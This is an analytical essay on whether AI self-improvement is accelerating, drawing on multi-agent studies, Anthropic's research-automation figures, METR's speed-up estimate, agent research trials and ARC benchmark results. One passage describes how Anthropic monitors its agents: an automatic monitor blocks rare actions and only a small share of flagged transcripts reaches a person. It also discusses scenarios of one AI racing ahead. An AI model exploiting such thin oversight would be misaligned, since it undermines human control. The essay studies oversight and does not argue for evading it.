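Competing agents can also get in each other's way. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource, such as a set of charging stations, that had room for one to six of them. The agents couldn't agree on turns and didn't know how many places there were. Johnson made some populations more sophisticated by mixing different models, letting agents learn from results, and letting them form groups.

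The more sophisticated populations did better when there were places for more than about half the agents, and worse when there were fewer. With one place, the most sophisticated population overloaded it 91.5% of the time. In the simplest population, each agent had a one in seven chance of trying to take the place, and a standard calculation puts the resulting overload rate at about 26%.

That comparison favors the simple agents, because Johnson set their probability to match the number of places, while the others had to learn. The language models were also tiny by 2026 standards, with 124 to 410 million weights, and they predicted the next number in a list. However, Johnson cites a separate test in which much larger commercial models did worse in the same game.

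The result shows that improving each member doesn't always improve the group, at least when members compete for something scarce and can't coordinate. Research agents might compete for computing time in a similar way, but a company could avoid most of the problem by having a program assign the time.

### Groups that check each other's work

A much smaller group did improve by working together. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) describes POLIS, a system of four different language models with one to four billion weights each. Each model solves problems alone, and the other three check its solutions. A solution enters a shared memory only if all three accept it and it is among the clearest. The models then train on that memory and go on to harder problems.

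| Version | Average score on four tests |
| --- | --- |
| The four models before they started | 41.5 |
| Full system | 54.8 |
| Without training on the saved solutions | 45.5 |
| Without checking by the other models | 37.8 |

Without the checks, the models ended up worse than they started, presumably because they learned from each other's mistakes, much as in model collapse.

Mixed groups also improved faster and further than groups of similar models. One possible reason is that different models miss different errors. Three checkers that each miss 30% of errors will together miss only 2.7% if their misses are independent, but 30% if they are copies that always miss the same errors. Henrich's worry about sameness therefore applies to checking as well as to new ideas, and a thousand copies of one model may catch few more mistakes than a single copy.

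POLIS dealt mostly with mathematics, where answers are clearly right or wrong, and its models were still catching up with larger ones. It therefore shows that a group can raise its members' ability, but not that the group can surpass the best existing AI.

Groups also need a good way to share what they find. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (Colas, Perez and colleagues, 2026), ten simulated players combine elements to discover new ones, such as water and fire to make steam. An AI system wrote and revised rules for who tells whom about which combinations. With the best rule, the group discovered 37% more elements than with the best standard arrangement.

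The successful rules accounted for what each player already knew. For example, a rule might send a recipe only to players who lacked one of its ingredients. When Colas and colleagues kept the same senders, receivers and timing but chose the messages at random, the advantage disappeared. Each player could take in only 20 messages at a time, so choosing the right messages mattered more than sending many. The AIs Patel imagined, by contrast, could meet with everybody at once.

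Moltbook and POLIS therefore differ mainly in organisation. Moltbook had vastly more agents and much more capable models, but nobody had given them a common task or a way to keep good answers and reject bad ones. Its failure is good evidence that having enough agents does not by itself lead to progress, but weak evidence that AI needs a human society to make progress, because developers can supply both of the things Moltbook lacked.

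However they are organised, agents still need a reliable check on their work. The models in POLIS could judge each other's mathematics well enough to improve. But models tend to overrate research proposals, and a group that accepted its members' weak ideas would build on them.

### A debate inside one model

A single model may be able to provide some of what a group provides. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer, with related models that lack this training, on 8,262 problems.

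The reasoning models' text read much more like a conversation. Compared with DeepSeek-V3's text, R1's was 35 percentage points more likely to contain a question followed by its answer, 21 points more likely to switch to another point of view, and 19 points more likely to reconcile conflicting views. The comparison controlled for the greater length of R1's reasoning. On one chemistry problem, R1's text included objections to its own assumptions and considered alternatives, while V3's went straight to a wrong answer.

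This alone doesn't show that the debate improves the answers, since both could be side effects of the same training. Kim and colleagues therefore ran two kinds of experiment:

- They found a pattern of activity inside a smaller version of R1 that goes with expressions of surprise in conversation. When they strengthened it, the model got more problems right, partly because it made more use of strategies such as checking its work.
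- They trained small models on an arithmetic game and rewarded only correct, properly formatted answers. The models began to question themselves and change perspective without any reward for doing so. Models that had first practised on dialogues also improved faster than those that had practised on monologues, especially early in training.

These experiments are good evidence that arguing back and forth helps a model reason, but weaker evidence that the model contains anything like a society. Strengthening surprise may work simply because it makes the model look again at what it has written, as a mathematician working alone might.

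The finding matters for the claim that improvement happens across a society rather than within one system. People often need someone else to point out a bad argument, and a model that can catch some of its own bad arguments needs less help from others. Evans, who co-wrote this study, nevertheless expects an intelligence explosion to involve many minds. The voices in a model's reasoning all come from the same weights, so if the model has never learned a fact, none of them can supply it. Separately trained models are less likely to share the same gap, which may partly explain why Zhuang's mixed groups did better than uniform ones.

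## How much research done by AI still depends on people

Those experiments tested groups of only AI agents. In an AI company, people work with models, computers and automatic tests. If any system is improving itself in 2026, it is such a company, so it matters which parts of the work its people still do.

### One round of improvement

Suppose a company wants its next model to make better use of the notes it saves during long tasks. One round of work might go roughly like this:

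| Step | In this example | Who mostly does it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a question | Decide that notes matter more than, say, reading images | People, with suggestions from models |
| Design an experiment | Pick a training method and some test tasks | People and models together |
| Write the code | Build the training program | Models, while people direct and review |
| Run it | Start the training and repair whatever crashes | Models, increasingly |
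| Judge the result | Decide whether the gain is real and worth keeping | Tests give the scores and people interpret them |
| Decide on release | Weigh the model's usefulness against its risks | People |

Models already help decide what to do next in research. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Maker's Code* describes a test that used real sessions from early 2026, in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems such as a training run that kept crashing. A separate Claude model compared the next steps suggested by the person and by Claude, and judged Claude's better in a meaningful share of cases. The judge may have preferred the same kinds of steps as Claude, though, and in the crash example a person had presumably already decided the problem was worth solving.

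### Code and the people who check it

Anthropic says that Claude writes 80% of the company's new code, and that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because counting lines measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code has become the bottleneck, which Anthropic describes as a case of Amdahl's law, in which speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part. Suppose an engineer's 40-hour week consists of 25 hours writing code, five reviewing it and ten deciding what to build. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the same work takes 17.5 hours, so the engineer gets 2.3 times as much done. Reviewing then rises from an eighth of the time to more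 than a quarter. Even if the writing took no time, the engineer would get only 2.7 times as much done.

A company can depend less on its engineers' time by letting AI review code as well as write it, but then fewer people know what the code does.

### How much of the work Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) says the company will update it regularly. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 types. Claude then investigated how staff carry out these tasks, and a separate Claude model graded AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

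By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. The Associated Press's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The jump from 1% to 26% may exaggerate how much Claude's ability changed. If "most" of a task means more than half, many tasks would cross that line at once if Claude went from doing 45% of a typical task to doing 55%. A Claude model also did the grading. And leading a quarter of the tasks doesn't mean Claude supplied a quarter of the important ideas.

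Human supervision can be quite limited. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August. An automatic monitor blocked about one action in 47,000. A second system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a person. The employees who assign the tasks also see some of the results, but AI does nearly all of this monitoring.

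### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to find out how much faster the company's models are improving, which none of the figures above measure. Its researchers examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before.

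| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

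METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if progress rose from 1 unit a year to 2, it would have reached 1.2 units a year without AI. If it rose only to 1.4, AI contributed about 0.3 units a year. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models wasn't the cause, but it thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

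The estimate covers "well-specified tasks", which a program or language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" that this could change soon.

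Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Critics who expect slow progress would most want to see that analysis, because they base their case largely on bottlenecks.

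There are other reasons for both caution and trust. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. But METR took no payment, and Mowshowitz says its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's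 early warning threshold.

### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it has probably sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The estimate has three steps:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. Training compute isn't growing any faster than before, so methods have to make up the whole difference. If methods used to supply half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast, and if they supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses two to three times.
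2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to rise by the square of the gain, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, and later ones take more work. The speed-up in labour therefore has to keep growing, and may now be about tenfold.

On these assumptions, progress doubles even though most of the extra labour is lost to waiting for experiments and to the growing difficulty of the problems. Defenders of the claim about pace expect losses of this kind. Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, because each better model speeds up the researchers again.

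Cotra's tenfold figure is an inference from METR's result, so it isn't separate evidence for it. The figure agrees with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about 12 times. But people judge their own speed-up badly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubted similar reports earlier in the year, citing a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

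Controlled experiments would be better, but they have become hard to run. METR reported in February 2026 that its newer data were unreliable because more and more developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Those developers may well be the ones AI helps most, so leaving them out probably makes the measured speed-up too small. Some developers also run several agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long any one task took.

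### Research questions from unpublished papers

METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions without clear answers, using two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models take on and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when the tables of data a model works on no longer resemble the data it was built for.

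An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question but not the paper. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional credit for GPUs, and full use of a computer and the web. The original papers' authors then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

| | Personas | Changing data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
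| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas resembled those of the human authors, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results.

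The agents had much worse judgement about what to do with those ideas. They gave up too soon on promising hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers also broke the conference's page limit, which alone would have got them rejected.

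The agents could ask an AI reviewer for feedback, and it did not recommend acceptance in any round. It raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found most serious, but listed them among minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. AI may already be better at judging research than at doing it, although both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. If AI is better at judging, developers could use its judgements as a training signal.

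Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. They examined only two papers. The graders, who are also co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. A rerun of one question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced nearly all the same failures, but developers have since released stronger models. The human authors had spent months on their questions, and nobody gave a human team the same six days. The time limit is only a partial excuse, though, since the agents didn't use all the time and money they had.

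Letting agents choose their own questions doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports on five papers written by such agents and reviewed by two AI models. The reviewers gave average scores of 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness but 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they thought the main answer was partly predictable from the study's design.

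These results and METR's can both be right. A company can make a great deal of progress by improving known measures, such as training speed or the number of programming tasks a model completes, and agents are good at that. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is of this kind and how much is open-ended. If most of it is open-ended, the acceleration should weaken as the well-defined improvements run out.

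### Who found the CRISPR-like enzymes

Even when AI finds something new, it can be hard to tell how much people contributed. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. That is nearly 20,000 hours of work, or about ten years for one person working full time.

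CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports Anthropic's response that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't access them.

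A little human guidance can make a large difference to research done by AI. Suppose a biologist's advice narrows a search from 1,000 families of genes to ten. The AI agents still do all the searching, and they would get nearly all the credit if it were assigned by hours worked. But without the advice, the search would take 100 times as long, nearly three months instead of 21 hours.

If nobody gave such advice, two groups may have reached the same result separately, as Bell and Gray did with the telephone. The discovery would then be Claude's own, but it would also suggest that existing knowledge had made it possible. One way to find out is to repeat the search with instructions from someone who had never heard of these enzymes. In either case, people had collected and sequenced the DNA. As of early October nobody knew what the enzymes do, and finding out will probably take laboratory work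 that agents can't do by searching a database.

### Which contributions are shrinking

People are doing less of the work of coding, running experiments and monitoring agents. The claim about pace depends on how much work people still do, because Amdahl's law applies to the whole research process. Cutting their share from a tenth to a hundredth raises the maximum speed-up from ten times to 100 times, so automating the last few human tasks could make the most difference. Experiments would still need computing power.

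There is less evidence that companies can do without human judgement about which questions to ask and when to abandon an approach. Their reliance on this judgement could also shrink in the way Salvaggio describes, with automated signals replacing people's judgements. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of agents on open scientific problems, uses checklists to grade the agents' papers and proposes adding to them the weaknesses that scientists find in the papers. This would spare scientists from repeating a criticism, but they would still have to notice each new kind of mistake first.

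People decide what to release as a matter of responsibility, not because models can't produce an opinion. A company could therefore keep people making this decision however capable its models became. That wouldn't necessarily slow self-improvement much, since staff can use a new model in their research before its release. A human decision would do more to control the pace if it came before a company trained a model or used it to develop its successor.

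The evidence on the location claim is mixed. In its favor, the system that is improving is a company with thousands of employees that relies on chip factories, power stations and other people's research, rather than a model working alone. But the company seems to have roughly doubled its pace in a year without any similar acceleration in the world around it, so improvement can speed up in one small part of a civilization. A model taking over the most important parts of training, with people only approving the results, would be much stronger evidence against the location claim than a rise in the share of code it writes.

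## How the claims of 2017 have fared

Chollet and Yudkowsky wrote in 2017, before either had seen a large language model. AI has since advanced enough for some of their claims to be tested, and Chollet has built tests of his own.

### Chollet's restatement in 2019

Two years after the essay, Chollet defended its main argument almost unchanged. In AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he says people who expect an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a property of a brain alone, "like the height of a building". As an example, he says Einstein might have stayed a patent clerk without the right problem at the right time.

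Chollet also repeated his claim that science makes linear progress. In AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he explains one way to measure this, which is to put discoveries on a timeline and rate their importance. If scientific output grew exponentially, important discoveries would come closer together over time, and he says they don't. The number of scientists and papers does grow exponentially, but he treats that as a measure of what science consumes. Newcomers to quantum mechanics have more to learn than their predecessors did, and the remaining experiments need more expensive equipment because physicists have already run the easy ones.

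He admitted that this is "not like a mathematical proof of anything". His essay's title had called an intelligence explosion impossible, so by 2019 he was defending the same conclusion with less certainty.

### Learning efficiently

Chollet conceded the main point about the no free lunch theorem in a 2019 paper, which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at chess, one after 50 games and the other after five million. By this definition, the first is far more intelligent. AlphaGo Zero, which needed millions of games to master Go, would count as extremely skilled but not very intelligent.

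The definition does little to defend the essay's conclusion. A program that learned AI research as inefficiently as AlphaGo Zero learned Go could still design better programs if it got enough practice quickly.

The paper also introduced a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to draw a line between single blue squares and turn any rectangle it crosses blue. The puzzles need only basic ideas such as counting and symmetry, but each has its own rule, so remembering old answers helps little.

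### The forecast that lasted six months

In the June 2024 interview *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Patel asked Chollet what it would mean if the largest model scored 80% on ARC a year later. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach that score, though he accepted that it might. In his view, language models store an enormous number of ready-made procedures and fetch the one that fits, whereas ARC requires a new procedure for each puzzle.

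The best language-model approach at the time scored 35%. Its developer, Jack Cole, had trained a small model on millions of generated puzzles and then briefly retrained it on each test puzzle. Chollet said it would have scored only 1% or 2% without the retraining. He told Patel that he would change his mind about language models if he saw enough cases of one adapting on the fly to something truly new.

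In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet, quoted in Willison's *10 posts tagged "francois-chollet"*, called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" and said o3 could adapt to new tasks as no earlier GPT model could. His forecast was wrong, and he changed his view for the reason he had given Patel.

It seems fair to count o3 against the forecast, though a defender could say that it was more than a language model. Chollet guessed that o3 searches through many possible lines of reasoning, much as a chess program searches through moves. But the reasoning is still text that the language model writes.

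The cheaper version cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. Willison estimates that the other version cost over $1.1 million.

### Scores up to December 2026

ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run competitions on these puzzles, has released two harder tests. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 and requires a solver to combine ideas in new ways. Chollet had suggested that o3 might score below 30% on it. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, o3 scored 1% or 2%.

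ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of games without instructions. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of allowed actions, and has to discover what the actions do and how to win. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score compares how many actions the agent takes with how many people take when playing for the first time. To get 100%, an agent must complete every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

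A harness is the software that connects a model to a game. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results* with the competition results of 4 December, which Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
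| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% to 87.5% |
| | November 2026 | Best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | o3 | 1% to 2% |
| | 2025 | Competition winner | 24.0% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| | December 2026 | Competition winner, running offline | 91.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.5% |
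| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% with adapter |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% with adapter |
| | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% standard, 97.7% with adapter |

The difference between the two setups is strong evidence for the embedding claim, because the model's weights are the same in both. OpenAI describes a similar finding from July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations.

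Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness that has a model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95%. They reran low-scoring games with more reasoning and kept the better result, which may account for part of the gain.

These results give much less support to the claim that situated intelligence limits self-improving AI. The models' setting improved in a few months through changes to software, which AI can write.

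### What a perfect score leaves out

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is impressive evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games efficiently. But the score counts only actions within the games, not what the model learned beforehand. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence also accounts for that earlier learning, so a perfect score doesn't establish that the model is as intelligent as a person in his sense.

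The games are also easier than research in that their designers made sure people could solve each one, whereas a researcher may spend years on a question that has no useful answer. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can invent new ideas.

Chollet wrote in January 2025 that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows some ability to handle unfamiliar problems but "says rather little" about how close a system is to human intelligence. He had already said when o3's results came out that passing the test would not amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), though critics may see his January statement as raising the standard after it had been met. None of the three tests measures whether a system can improve itself, which was the main subject of the 2017 essay.

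### Whether Chollet has changed position

Chollet has largely dropped his essay's claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In 2024 he told Patel that humans have it, describing it as the ability to approach any problem and master it quickly with very little data.

His company, Ndea, is also trying to build a system that improves itself. In the 2025 talk that The Decoder covers, he describes roughly how it would work:

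1. A neural network extracts reusable ideas from large amounts of data and stores them in a library.
2. When the system meets a new problem, the network suggests which ideas might help.
3. A search program combines them into a program that solves the problem.
4. The system adds any useful new ideas to the library, where they can help with later problems.

This is a form of recursive self-improvement. In 2017 Chollet argued that civilization improves itself because people build up a stock of shared tools, and Ndea's library would be such a stock inside one AI system. He could still expect bottlenecks to keep the system's progress slow, so the project doesn't commit him to predicting an intelligence explosion.

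GPT-6 Astra's results partly support Chollet's view of what was missing from language models. He said in 2024 that AI needed to compose new programs for new problems. According to ARC Prize, Astra turned each game's mechanics into logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. But Astra is a large model from OpenAI, and it did this before Ndea had produced the different kind of system Chollet thinks is necessary.

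Chollet now expects AGI around 2030 (Lightcone, *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*, 2026). This is compatible with his 2017 essay, which predicted that civilization would eventually create superhuman AI. He has therefore narrowed his position but not retracted the essay's conclusion that one system can't improve itself explosively.

### Yudkowsky's expectations

Yudkowsky made fewer predictions in his reply, but he used AlphaGo Zero to illustrate how quickly a machine can learn without human examples and took seriously the possibility that one system could get far ahead of everyone else.

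Developers first trained general-purpose AI models on human text and only later added practice like AlphaGo Zero's. Learning from scratch can still work on narrower tasks. A 76-million-parameter model that learned this way scored 35.7% on a public version of ARC-AGI-2, according to Faisal, though the best scores are far higher.

Modern AI is also unlike the seed AI that Yudkowsky described in 2002, which was supposed to understand its own design. He and Nate Soares acknowledge this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which describes today's AI as grown rather than crafted. They don't find this reassuring, because developers have less control over something they don't understand.

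On the evidence so far, a few companies are close together at the front, and no single system has raced past the rest of civilization. With adapters, OpenAI's GPT-6 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 on 2 September. ARC Prize lists a Google model at 97.5% six weeks later and an Anthropic model at 97.7% about ten weeks later. Scores this close to 100% can hide large differences, and the gaps are wider with the standard harness, where Anthropic leads. Other companies are much further behind: xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10% in September, and a DeepSeek model scored 6% in October.

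Yudkowsky could reply that the race he had in mind hasn't started. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* still treats AI that can fully build its own successors as a future possibility. If such an AI made research 50 times as fast, a ten-week lead would equal almost ten years of progress at the old pace. A small lead today is therefore weak evidence that leads will stay small.

The figure of 50 comes from Yudkowsky's guess about researchers who think a thousand times faster. Cotra's estimate of the current speed-up allows a rough comparison: if researchers' labour and computing power matter equally, a thousandfold increase in labour would make methods improve about 32 times as fast, before allowing for problems getting harder. This is fairly close to Yudkowsky's guess, but it applies the rule to a far larger increase than the roughly tenfold one Cotra was estimating.

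### Whether progress is linear

Some people who follow AI closely still agree with Chollet about the pace of progress. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. This is evidence against a steady linear trend, but not yet evidence of exponential growth, which would require the rate to keep rising. If progress ran at one unit a year for several years and then at two, its graph would be two straight lines with a bend between them.

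ARC scores can't settle this, although they rose very quickly. A score can't go above 100%, so progress on any such test eventually slows, regardless of how the underlying ability is changing.

Chollet's claim about science as a whole is harder to test, because it depends on how people rate discoveries. Experts have had a century to see what followed from quantum mechanics but only weeks to see what follows from a proof published in November. They may therefore underrate recent work, which would make progress look slower than it is.

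### The claims one by one

| Claim | Who made it | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence depends on its setting | Chollet | GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% or 100% on the same test, depending on the software around it | Supported |
| There is no general intelligence, and all AI is narrowly specialised | Chollet | The same models write software, prove theorems and learn unfamiliar games, though unevenly | Contradicted |
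| Exceptional brains don't bring exceptional achievement | Chollet | Highly gifted children later earn far more doctorates and patents than average, but no human data cover abilities far above the human range | Contradicted for people, untested for machines |
| Human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI | Chollet | METR guesses that AI's help accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic | Contradicted |
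| Science makes linear progress | Chollet | The answer depends on how people rate discoveries | Untested |
| Self-improvement in AI brings roughly linear progress | Chollet | Anthropic's pace has about doubled, but nobody knows whether it will keep rising | Contradicted over the past year, untested in the long run |
| A superhuman AI won't develop AI greater than itself | Chollet | Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's model-development work but does none of it fully autonomously | Untested |
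| Civilization as a whole will create superhuman AI | Chollet | AI companies still rely on human writing, thousands of employees and outside chip factories | Supported so far |
| A language model probably won't score 80% on ARC within a year | Chollet, in 2024 | o3 scored 87.5% six months later | Contradicted |
| Needing a setting doesn't by itself keep AI near the human level | Yudkowsky | AI has gone beyond what people knew in Go and mathematics | Supported |
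| AI can surpass people by practising, without human examples | Yudkowsky | AlphaGo Zero did so in Go, but general-purpose models started from human text | Supported for games, untested for general ability |
| One system could get far ahead of the rest of civilization | Yudkowsky | Three companies are close together, and no AI yet builds its successors alone | Untested |
| Researchers who think a thousand times faster might speed up AI progress fifty times | Yudkowsky | Current estimates concern a speed-up in labour of only about ten times | Untested |
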